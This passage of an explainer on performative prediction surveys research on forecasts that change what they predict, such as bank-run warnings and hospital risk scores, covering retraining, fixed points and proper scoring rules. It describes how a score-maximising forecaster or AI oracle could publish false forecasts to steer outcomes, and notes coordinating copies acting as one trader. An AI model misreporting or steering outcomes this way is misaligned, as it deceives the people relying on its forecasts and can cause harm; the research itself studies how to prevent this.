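For each recorded label y, ordinary training treats y as fixed and differentiates (p − y)² to get 2(p − y). The average over the labels is only 2(p − R(p)). More data make this average more precise but don't add the omitted term, because no individual record shows what the label would have been under a slightly different forecast.

At p = 0.25 the ordinary gradient is zero, so training stops. The full gradient there is 0.1, so a slightly lower forecast would reduce the loss. At p = 1/6 the full gradient's two terms, −0.133 and 0.133, cancel. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study the same omission for an oracle whose predictions can influence the world. They find that using a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant during differentiation, leads to fixed point predictions.

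The omitted term pushes the forecast away from one half if people's response to publication makes the event more likely (R′ is positive), and towards one half if it makes the event less likely. With R(p) = 0.4 − 0.2p, for instance, the fixed point is 0.333 and the optimum is 0.357. The optimal forecast overstates the risk, because people's precautions bring the true probability down to 0.329. A hospital's readmission model could similarly lower its loss by raising more alarms than the patients' condition justifies.

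The term can still affect development when it is left out of the gradient. Suppose a developer publishes 0.25 in one region and 0.20 in another, then keeps whichever forecast had the lower loss. If the regions respond in the same way and don't affect each other, the expected losses are 0.1875 and 0.184, so 0.20 has the lower expected loss even though 24% of the banks there fail. The developer never differentiated R, but the trial still measured its effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that do this deliberately, by deploying small variations of a model and moving in whichever direction lowers the performative risk. A claim that a system only fits its labels therefore has to cover how developers choose between models as well as how each model is trained. Experiments are needed to show whether particular training methods pick up the missing term.

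### How far apart the two solutions can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. For the forecast that tends to 0.25, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance between the two points is 0.083. They conclude that retraining approximately minimises the performative risk when the loss is curved enough and the data are not too sensitive to the model.

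The bound is much less reassuring when people respond more strongly to the forecast. Suppose the earlier bank-run figures lie on a straight line, so that 30% of banks fail after a forecast of 0, 90% fail after a forecast of 1, and R(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p. The slope is below 1, so retraining still converges, this time to 0.75. The expected loss is 0.3 − 0.2p², which decreases as p rises from 0 to 1. An optimiser that accounts for the forecast's influence therefore chooses p = 1, a forecast of certain failure. 90% of the banks then fail, and the expected loss is 0.1, compared with 0.1875 at the fixed point.

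In this example the performative risk curves downwards everywhere, even though the conditions for successful retraining hold. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this is possible in general. This shape makes the optimum harder to find, because methods that improve a model step by step can get stuck at a worse solution.

The example also shows how much harm fitting labels alone can cause. At the stable forecast, 75% of the banks fail, compared with 30% when the forecast is zero. Each retraining step set the forecast to the latest failure rate, and publishing that forecast raised the next failure rate until the two matched. No step favoured a forecast because it would cause failures. Steering would raise the failure rate by another 15 percentage points.

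### Neural networks and environments with memory

The retraining theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the set-up so that the data depend on the model's prediction function instead of its parameters. This describes a question-answering system more naturally, since depositors react to published answers and never see the parameters. Renumbering a network's units changes its parameter vector but leaves every answer the same, so a change can be large when measured in parameters even though the public would notice no difference. Squared error is also convex in the answer, even when it isn't convex in the parameters.

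Non-convexity is a bigger problem for a developer who wants the optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find it only if the performative risk as a whole is convex, a much stronger requirement than smoothness in how the data respond. Without that convexity, the developer has to explore by deploying models partly to see how they change the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to explore less. Each deployment gives the developer data, not just a score, so the developer can calculate how any other model would have performed on those data. The developer still has to estimate how the other model would have changed the data.

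Bertrand and colleagues (2023), cited by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, proved that retraining a generative model on its own data converges if the amount of data from earlier models in the next training set is small enough. This resembles the condition on ε, which also requires the model's effect on the data to be weak enough for retraining to converge.

The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But real depositors remember last month's warning. The survey treats environments with memory as a separate setting, closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions change the state it faces later.

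Memory can delay the effect of a deployment on the data. Suppose the failure rate in the first bank example starts at 20% and moves only halfway each month towards the level that the current forecast would eventually produce. A forecast of 0.9 would bring the rate to 38% if it stayed in place, but after one month the rate is 29%, so a developer who evaluates the forecast then sees only half its effect. Monthly retraining still approaches 0.25, but from then on each round closes 40% of the remaining distance instead of 80%. Brown and colleagues (2022), whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, judge a model by the data that would result once its effects had settled, and prove that retraining can still converge to a stable point.

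People may also remember whether earlier forecasts were right. Góis and colleagues (2024), in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, study a setting in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the forecaster and so change how strongly people respond. This could weaken steering that understates bank risk. Depositors who keep hearing 17% while 23% of the banks fail may eventually stop listening, and a forecast that nobody acts on can't lower the failure rate. But in the bank-run example, a forecast of certain failure would be right nine times out of ten, so depositors would have little reason to stop believing it.

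## Estimating how predictions change outcomes

In the bank examples so far, the response function R was given, but a real developer would have to estimate it. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe a setting where this is easier than in general. Each case has features x that the prediction can't change, such as a bank's past balance sheets. The system publishes a prediction ŷ, and the event then happens with a probability that depends on both x and ŷ. Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. It excludes strategic classification, where people change the features themselves.

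### Why past records usually hide the effect

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when existing records are enough to estimate what predictions do. They want to know

$$M(x,\hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\big]$$

which is the expected outcome for a case with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ, regardless of what the system would have predicted. The difficulty is that most predictors are deterministic. Two banks with the same features get the same forecast, so the records never show how such a bank fares under a different one.

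Suppose banks fail at a rate of 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a risk score between 0 and 1 and ŷ is the published forecast of the failure rate. If the system publishes ŷ = 0.6x, the failure rate is 0.3x + 0.3x, or 0.6x, so every forecast is correct and retraining changes nothing. An analyst who has only the records can't tell whether the failure rate is 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, 0.6x regardless of the forecast, or simply ŷ, because all three formulas fit equally well. But if the system published a forecast of zero for a bank with x = 1, the formulas would give failure rates of 30%, 60% and zero, respectively.

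Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the predictor is deterministic and its predictions affect outcomes, the effect can't be identified from the records without further assumptions, however many records there are. Leaving the predictions out of the dataset doesn't avoid the problem, because a model fitted while one predictor was in use loses accuracy when another replaces it. If the effect is linear, the extra loss grows with the square of the effect's strength and the square of the distance between the two predictors' answers.

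### What can reveal it

The most dependable remedy is to randomise the forecasts. Suppose the system adds noise, so that some banks with x = 1 get a forecast of 0.4 and others get 0.8. If 50% of the first group fail and 70% of the second, a gap of 0.4 in the forecast has produced a gap of 0.2 in the failure rate, which recovers the coefficient of 0.5. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the effect, but it measures the effect only for forecasts that the noise sometimes produces. Some systems already add noise for other reasons, such as protecting privacy. A lender that did so would assign interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents.

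Discrete answers can also help estimate how a prediction changes the outcome. If a system answers "will fail" for scores above 0.5 and "will survive" otherwise, banks scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical but get opposite answers. If 35% of the banks scoring 0.49 fail and 60% of those scoring 0.51 do, the answer probably accounts for the 25-point difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that every other cause of failure varies smoothly across the threshold. The estimate applies only near the threshold, unless the answer has the same effect at every score.

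Finally, the analyst can estimate the forecast's effect if the predictor is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the system publishes 0.4x + 0.2x² instead, and banks then fail at a rate of 0.5x + 0.1x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of x is linear, the x² term in the outcomes must come from the forecast. Its coefficient is 0.2 in the forecast and 0.1 in the outcomes, so the forecast's effect is again 0.5.

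The method depends heavily on knowing that the direct effect is linear. The records would look the same if forecasts had no effect and the banks' own risk followed the curve. The method also stops working as the predictor gets better. With a linear effect like this one, a forecast that exactly matches the outcomes it produces is a multiple of the direct effect, as 0.6x is twice 0.3x. Retraining to a stable point therefore removes the mismatch the analyst needs between the forecast and the direct effect.

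Some such assumption is unavoidable without randomisation. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) considers studies that lack overlap, meaning that some kinds of case never receive some treatments. It proves that even a small failure of overlap makes the treatment effect impossible to recover from some datasets, unless one restricts the possible outcome distributions.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census income data. They kept the real features, chose a formula for how predictions affect income, and generated 200,000 training examples under one predictor. They then trained a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the first predictor's output, and tested it on data generated under a very different predictor, one trained on shuffled labels.

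When the first predictor was deterministic and linear, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. Its error was high even when the real effect was weak, and it did worse than a model that ignored predictions. Adding even a little noise to the predictions, giving the predictor squared features, or rounding its outputs solved the problem, and the error fell to that of a model trained directly on the new predictor's data. With 5,000 examples, however, the error grew and became more variable as the new predictor's answers differed more from the old one's, so the researchers advise changing a deployed model gradually.

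The researchers wrote the formula for the response themselves, so these experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold. One assumption is that a prediction about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Bank runs can violate it, because depositors who read that one bank will fail may also withdraw from neighbouring banks. Randomising forecasts bank by bank would then give the wrong estimate of what happens when a new model changes all the forecasts at once.

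### How many random predictions it takes

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn randomisation into a test that developers can run before they have a model. While collecting data, they assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip and compare the outcomes. Comparing outcomes under an expert's predictions would be misleading, because experts predict failure for banks that are already in trouble. If the event happens at rate a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other, they estimate that each group needs

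$$N = 3.841\times\frac{2(a_0+a_1)-(a_0+a_1)^2}{2(a_0-a_1)^2}$$

cases for a test at the 5% significance level. In the bank-run example, where the rates are 30% and 90%, that is about five banks per group. If the prediction only raises the rate from 30% to 30.1%, it is about 1.6 million. Both numbers are somewhat optimistic. The formula puts the average result exactly on the significance threshold, so a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and catching it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

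The researchers also reused data from a fashion website that had randomised where recommended items appeared on the page, treating position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. They found a tiny effect in the men's data, but detected it in only 52% of samples of size 100,000.

A test that compares averages can also miss effects that cancel out. If a warning ruins some banks by frightening depositors and saves as many others by alerting the central bank, the overall failure rate doesn't change. The test can also do harm, because here it requires announcing at random that sound banks will fail. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if the effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of trials and no other method can detect it.

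An estimate from one group may not apply to everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the error from generalizing from a sample to the wider population when predictions affect the sample, the population or both. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the population makes them false. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) addresses how to draw statistically valid conclusions when predictions shift the data.

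### Learning by deploying

A developer can also learn about the response by trying out different models. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, study how to do this without deploying too many bad ones. They measure the total cost of T deployments by the performative regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,PR(\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}PR(\theta)\Big)$$

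Regret here is measured against the performative optimum, so a developer who never steers outcomes keeps accumulating it. In the example with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, publishing the accurate forecast of 0.25 a hundred times produces a total regret of about 0.42.

The problem resembles a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines and sees only the payout from each pull. Deploying a model provides more information than a pull, because the developer can use the resulting data to score any other model. The sensitivity ε limits how much those data would have differed if the other model had been deployed instead.

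Suppose the developer publishes 0.25, sees that 25% of the banks fail, and knows that ε is at most 0.2. If the failure rate stayed at 25%, a forecast of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.61. Publishing 0.9 could shift the failure rate by at most 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.13, which would lower the loss by at most 0.13. The loss would therefore be at least 0.48, compared with 0.1875 for the forecast of 0.25. The same calculation rules out every forecast below 0.05 or above 0.45, so the developer can reject them all after one deployment, without telling depositors that a bank has a 90% chance of failing.

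The full algorithm repeats this in phases. It spreads trial models over the options that remain, deploys them, eliminates whatever the results rule out, and then continues with a finer spacing. Its regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}$$

apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the models. L<sub>z</sub> limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and d measures roughly how many dimensions the near-optimal models spread over. The loss needn't be convex. If predictions barely affect the data, only the √T term matters, and the average regret per deployment soon becomes small.

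For large models the guarantee is much weaker. With d = 1 the second term grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>, but with d = 20 it grows as T<sup>21/22</sup>, so the average regret hardly falls over any realistic number of deployments. The algorithm also requires a known bound on ε in advance and an environment without memory.

### Accurate forecasts without a model of the response

The theorem in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, by Juan Carlos Perdomo, holds even if the forecaster never learns R. His standard of accuracy is performative multicalibration. Given a collection of tests c, a predictor meets the standard to within a tolerance τ if

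$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big| \le \tau \quad\text{for every } c$$

where p is the published forecast and y is the outcome that follows. A test that always equals 1 only requires the average forecast to match the average outcome. Other tests look for errors among particular kinds of case or at particular levels of forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to the outcome indistinguishability described earlier.

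The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Existing algorithms keep the average error on every test small against any such opponent, and a public that reacts to forecasts can't cause more error than an opponent trying to make them fail. Perdomo runs one of these algorithms for n rounds on real responses and saves the prediction rule from each round. The final predictor picks one of the n rules at random each time it makes a forecast. With standard algorithms, its error on the tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

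One such algorithm, called K29, shows why R needn't be continuous. For each forecast it might make, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar cases with similar forecasts. A positive total means that forecasts like this one have been too low. The algorithm looks for a forecast where the total is zero, and publishes 0 or 1 if there is none. Grunberg and Modigliani needed the public's response to be continuous so that the gap between forecast and outcome had to pass through zero. K29 instead requires the total to be continuous, which the developer can guarantee by choosing the weights. The drawbacks are that the tests must also vary smoothly with the forecast and that the final predictor must be random.

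The theorem covers only bounded outcomes and cases where the forecasts don't change the features. Perdomo also says that passing the tests doesn't make a forecast desirable. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A predictor that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to any desired precision. But the event then happens about half the time, and the expected squared error is about 0.25, which is essentially the worst any forecast can produce here. Forecasting 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01, because the event would match the forecast 99% of the time.

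He also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes suitable tests is at least approximately a stable point. His method can therefore reach stable points, as retraining does, even when outcomes respond to predictions with sudden jumps. But it does not tend to find the optimum, because it corrects past errors without estimating what another forecast would have caused.

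### What a model of one's own influence is for

Kim and Perdomo use cases with randomly assigned predictions to learn a single model of how outcomes depend on features and predictions. Their method applies to yes-or-no outcomes and a finite set of possible predictions. For any loss in a chosen collection, one can then calculate a nearly optimal prediction from the model without retraining. The collection can include losses for accuracy and losses for steering outcomes in opposite directions. The model can be much simpler than the true relationship because it only has to lead to good decisions under those losses.

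The example with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p shows how much then depends on the objective. Anyone who knows this function can choose any of these forecasts:

| Objective | Published forecast | Share of banks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Match the outcome | 0.25 | 25% |
| Lowest squared error | 1/6 | 23.3% |
| Fewest failures | 0 | 20% |
| Most failures | 1 | 40% |

An honest forecaster who knows R can forecast 0.25 immediately, without rounds of retraining, but someone else could use R to cause as many failures as possible. Kim and Perdomo use squared error as their example of a loss designed for accurate forecasting, yet here even minimizing squared error leads to steering the outcome. A developer who wants honest correction has to require a forecast that matches the outcome it produces, and must still choose between such forecasts when there are several fixed points.

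Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to both self-consistent forecasts and deliberate steering when predictions decide who gets help. In one example, a model rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who relied on the rating would send these patients home, and more of them would die. To stay accurate, the forecast would have to rate them as middling risk, so that they received middling care and had middling outcomes. Steering might get them admitted, but it assumes that everyone already agrees on the goal. It can also change how people respond to predictions, which it relies on. In an invented example, caseworkers notice that someone has shifted the risk scores and start using them differently, which defeats the purpose of the shift.

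One proposal is to predict what would happen under each available decision, such as a patient's risk if admitted and if sent home. Doctors could then choose for themselves, and people with different goals could use the same predictions. This still requires identifying the effect of each decision, which involves all the difficulties described above. The approach also suits private decisions, such as whether to admit a patient, better than public forecasts. If a system published a bank's risk of failure with and without a central bank loan, depositors would see both estimates, and their reaction could change the risk.

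## Scoring a forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

Most of the examples so far have used squared error as the loss, and a forecaster who could change the outcome often had a reason to misreport. A developer might hope to remove that reason by choosing a better loss, which would be much easier than estimating R.

Statisticians call such a formula a scoring rule. It gives a forecast p the score S(p, i) if outcome i happens, and higher scores are better. Write S(p, q) for the average score of the forecast p when the outcomes have probabilities q. The rule is proper if

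$$S(q,q)\ge S(p,q)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Two strictly proper rules matter most here:

- The logarithmic rule gives the score ln p<sub>i</sub>, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened.
- The quadratic rule gives 2p<sub>i</sub> minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. With two outcomes this equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so it ranks forecasts exactly as squared error does.

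The logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. If a bank has a 30% chance of failing whatever anyone says, a forecast of 0.3 has an average logarithmic score of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.1.

The definition holds q constant while p varies, so its guarantee does not apply when q depends on p. A forecaster can also gain by changing q, because the average score of a perfectly accurate forecast, G(q) = S(q, q), depends on q. Under both rules, G is lowest when all outcomes are equally likely, so accurate forecasts score higher on more predictable events.

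### Why the best report is usually not a fixed point

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster who knows the response function and publishes the forecast with the highest expected score. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after publication. They show that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that probability but under which some other forecast has a higher expected score.

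The construction starts from an extreme case in which every forecast comes true exactly, R(p) = p. The forecaster can then pick any event, and picks a predictable one. If the response is slightly weaker, say R(p) = 0.03 + 0.9p, the only fixed point is 0.3, where the expected squared error is 0.21. A forecast of 0 is false, since 3% of the banks then fail, but its expected squared error is only 0.03.

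One might suspect that such cases are rare. For two outcomes, the derivative of the expected score is

$$\frac{d}{dp}S\big(p,R(p)\big)=G''(p)\big(R(p)-p\big)+R'(p)\,G'(p)$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second is the general form of the term that ordinary training leaves out. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be optimal only if the second is also zero. This requires either the public's response or G to be flat at that forecast. Under the two rules above, G is flat only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, from a distribution that gives no single value or slope a positive probability, the probability of either condition holding at a fixed point is zero. The same is true for more than two outcomes.

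That assumption excludes a forecast that nobody acts on, because its response function is flat everywhere. By this standard, independence between forecast and outcome is a special case that any slight influence would break, though it is very common in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover fixed points at 0 or 1, or establish how wrong the best report will be.

### How large the error can be

The same derivative limits the error. For two outcomes, the best report satisfies

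$$|p-R(p)|\;\le\;|R'(p)|\,\frac{|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

The first factor, the slope of R, is how strongly people respond. The second depends only on the scoring rule. For the quadratic rule, it is the distance from p to one half, which is at most 0.5, so if the slope of R is 0.2, the report can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points. For the logarithmic rule, the second factor never exceeds about 0.224, so the limit with the same slope is about 4.5 points.

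The logarithmic rule has another advantage for rare events, where percentage points are a poor measure of error. A forecast of 0 for a bank with a 3% chance of failing is off by only three points, but anyone who relied on it would buy no insurance. The logarithmic rule never makes 0 or 1 the best report when the true probability is neither, whereas the quadratic rule often does, because the logarithmic penalty is infinite if an outcome the forecaster called impossible happens. The error in the odds under the logarithmic rule is still substantial near 0 and 1.

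With two outcomes, a developer can make the second factor as small as desired by choosing a rule for which

$$G'(p)=e^{Kp}$$

The factor is then 1/K at every forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope of R is at most 0.2, the developer needs K = 20. But this makes the stakes very uneven. A given small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score almost 800 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one third, and nearly nine million times as much at 90% as at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert this way, and that an AI system trained with the rule might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule with a small enough error has uneven stakes. The ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

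Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below some limit, however high the stakes. Suppose the bank can fail, be taken over or survive. Each forecast is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. A forecaster can move the report sideways along a contour line of the bowl, where G stays the same. They construct a public response that moves the true probabilities up the side of the bowl whenever the report moves along the contour. The sideways error barely lowers the score and the uphill movement raises it by more, so the forecaster gains by misreporting. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because there is no sideways direction. For weak responses, the limit is proportional to the slope of the response. The limit they prove is about 0.013 times the slope, compared with a bound of 0.82 times the slope for the quadratic rule,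 so a much better rule than the quadratic one may exist for three outcomes.

To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and a linear response, the worst errors reached the theoretical bound for every slope up to 0.5. They then drew 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes. In each of these, announcing an outcome as certain produces its own randomly chosen set of true probabilities. They dropped 52 cases in which the computation took more than two minutes, which left 948:

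| Straight-line distance from the best report | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities after publication | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Wrongly shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. Errors tended to be larger when people responded more strongly (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41). I wouldn't read these averages as estimates for real forecasts, because a random response of this kind gives the forecaster far more influence than most forecasters have.

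### A bank run with three fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper's AI system that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers respond so that the true probability becomes

$$R(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The second part is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Retraining converges to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. Starting at 0.5, retraining gives 0.476, then 0.446, and reaches 0.107 after eleven rounds. The forecast 0.6 is accurate, but retraining reaches it only by starting there, because the slope of R at that point is 1.225 and any small deviation grows. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small deviations shrink.

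A score maximiser's choice of report doesn't depend on where it starts. The table compares the fixed points with the best reports under the two rules. It shows losses, so lower is better.

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
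| 0.973 (best, logarithmic) | 93.7% | 0.060 | 0.252 |
| 1 (best, quadratic) | 94.6% | 0.054 | infinite |

Among the accurate forecasts, both rules rank 0.6 last and leave 0.1 and 0.9 tied, even though the bank is fairly safe at 0.1 and a panic is almost certain at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point lying between others never scores best under any strictly proper rule. The exponential rule breaks the tie in favour of 0.9 because its G rises with p, and its mirror image, whose G falls as p rises, would favour 0.1. A developer who uses the exponential rule or its mirror image to obtain honest forecasts therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, between more bank runs and fewer.

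None of the fixed points is the best report under the two standard rules. A system that reports probabilities scores highest here by saying a run is certain when the true chance is 94.6%, which causes a panic and gives readers a false number. The usual warning that oracles will make self-fulfilling prophecies, as in Everitt and colleagues' bankruptcy example, is accurate for a system that can only answer yes or no. If a forecast came true exactly as stated, the system would at least be reporting honestly. When people respond to a forecast by preventing the event, the best report can be false without being self-fulfilling at all.

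*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. No forecast for them is accurate, and ordinary gradient training keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximises its score reports exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. This is the more predictable of the two outcomes, but the worse one for patients.

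### Objectives that lead back to fixed points

Since changing the scoring formula doesn't reliably help, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the forecaster maximises. In all their alternatives, the forecaster holds the outcome's probability constant while choosing its forecast. The simplest is retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, its stable points are exactly the fixed points.

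The fixed point that retraining reaches isn't selected to serve any purpose, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as a safety advantage. But it can depend on a small difference in the first forecast. In the newspaper example, a first forecast of 0.61 instead of 0.59 raises the eventual chance of a run from 10% to 90%.

The same score can produce either behaviour, depending on how training uses it. Ordinary training treats the recorded outcome as unaffected by the forecast, and tends towards fixed points. If the developer instead uses the score as a reward for policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring reports more frequent, the target is the performative optimum. A language model trained on cross-entropy loss could therefore end up with different forecasts from one rewarded for its logarithmic score, although the loss and the score differ only in sign.

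No-regret learning extends the idea to a long series of forecasts. A forecaster's regret is how much more it would have scored if it had reported the true probabilities of the outcomes that followed its forecasts, with those outcomes unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that the average regret goes to zero if and only if the average error does. The forecasts needn't converge and can move between fixed points. An accurate forecaster that never steers outcomes therefore has no expected regret under this definition, unlike under Jagadeesan and colleagues' measure.

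A prediction market can have a similar effect if no trader is large. In the model Oesterheld and colleagues use, each trader submits a forecast, the public reacts to the capital-weighted average, and a proper rule scores each trader separately. A trader with a share w of the capital has a share w of the influence, so the bound on its error is multiplied by w. With a hundred equal traders, the quadratic rule and a slope of 0.2, no trader is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If one trader holds most of the capital, the small traders still forecast accurately, but the market price can be wrong. The model assumes that everyone knows R, that the market reaches an equilibrium, and that traders act separately. A hundred copies of one system that coordinated their reports would have the influence of a single large trader.

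*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes giving the forecaster a constant score, minus a penalty for misreports that an audit detects. Adding audits to a proper score isn't enough to prevent misreports. In one of Chan's models, publishing a forecast moves the true probability part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. If it moves halfway and the original value is 0.7, a quadratic score with a moderate audit penalty makes 0.8 the best report. A penalty ten times larger lowers the best report to 0.71, which is still wrong. With a constant score, the forecaster can gain only by avoiding the penalty, so it reports 0.7.

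This solution requires the auditor to have some way to judge the true probability, which is much of what the forecast was supposed to provide, because the expected charge depends on the distance between the report and that probability. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a charge on an algorithm. The result also depends on which probability the auditor treats as true. Chan's second model describes elections, where a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite's original chance is 90% and the auditor uses that as the true probability, the audit rewards a forecast of 90%, but publishing it lowers the chance to about 64%, so the forecast passes the audit despite being wrong by about 26 points.

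### Advice about which action to take

Separate forecasts for each available action let decision-makers choose for themselves, but they also give the forecaster a new way to manipulate that choice, by lying about the actions that nobody will take.

Suppose a central bank is choosing between two plans to save a bank. The first has a 50% chance of working and the second 25%. If an adviser reports these chances honestly, the central bank picks the first plan, and the adviser's average logarithmic score is −0.69. If the adviser instead claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the central bank picks the second. The adviser's honest forecast for that plan scores −0.56 on average, which is better because the plan's result is more predictable. Nobody discovers the lie, since nobody tries the first plan. Othman and Sandholm (2010), from whom Hudson takes the numbers in this example, proved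 more generally that if a single adviser is scored by a rule that treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker who always picks the action with the best forecast can't be sure of getting the best action.

Hudson describes two earlier ways around this result. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) let the adviser choose the action and reward it in proportion to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. This requires the decision-maker to specify what counts as good. Chen and colleagues (2011) have the decision-maker choose at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen. This rewards honesty about every action, but a hospital can't reasonably commit to occasionally withholding treatment.

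Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters in competition. After the decision-maker takes action a and outcome o occurs, forecaster i receives

$$S_i=s(p_{i,a},o)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_{j,a},o)$$

where s is an ordinary strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike and n is the number of forecasters. The scores add up to zero. A more predictable outcome raises everyone's first term and everyone's second term equally, so forecasters with the same forecasts gain nothing by steering towards it.

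The decision-maker must also judge each action only by the most favourable forecast anyone has given for it, and take the action that looks best. Hudson proves that all the forecasters reporting honestly is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly about that action.

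The proof shows that when one forecaster misreports, another can gain by reporting the truth. In any equilibrium, every forecaster's expected score is zero. If one forecaster exaggerates how good a bad action is and the decision-maker takes it, another can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, and so score above zero. If a forecaster understates how good the best action is, a rival can report it truthfully, get it chosen and again score above zero. In the hospital example, suppose one forecaster claims that 95% of patients would die even with extra care, and the other correctly says 20%. The doctors use the more favourable number and provide the care. With logarithmic scoring, the honest forecaster gains about 1.9 points on average and the other loses as much.

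Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes, actions and forecasters alike can achieve this, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. A long list of actions needn't be an obstacle, because the decision-maker can compare one half of the list with the other, keep the better half and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

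The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and it describes only equilibria, not how forecasters would reach them. The decision-maker may find the rule hard to follow when forecasts conflict, because it ignores all but the most favourable one. Forecasts about actions not taken can also remain somewhat wrong. Another decision rule tries whichever action the forecasters disagree about. This rewards honesty about every action, but even slight errors in the forecasts make the choice effectively random.

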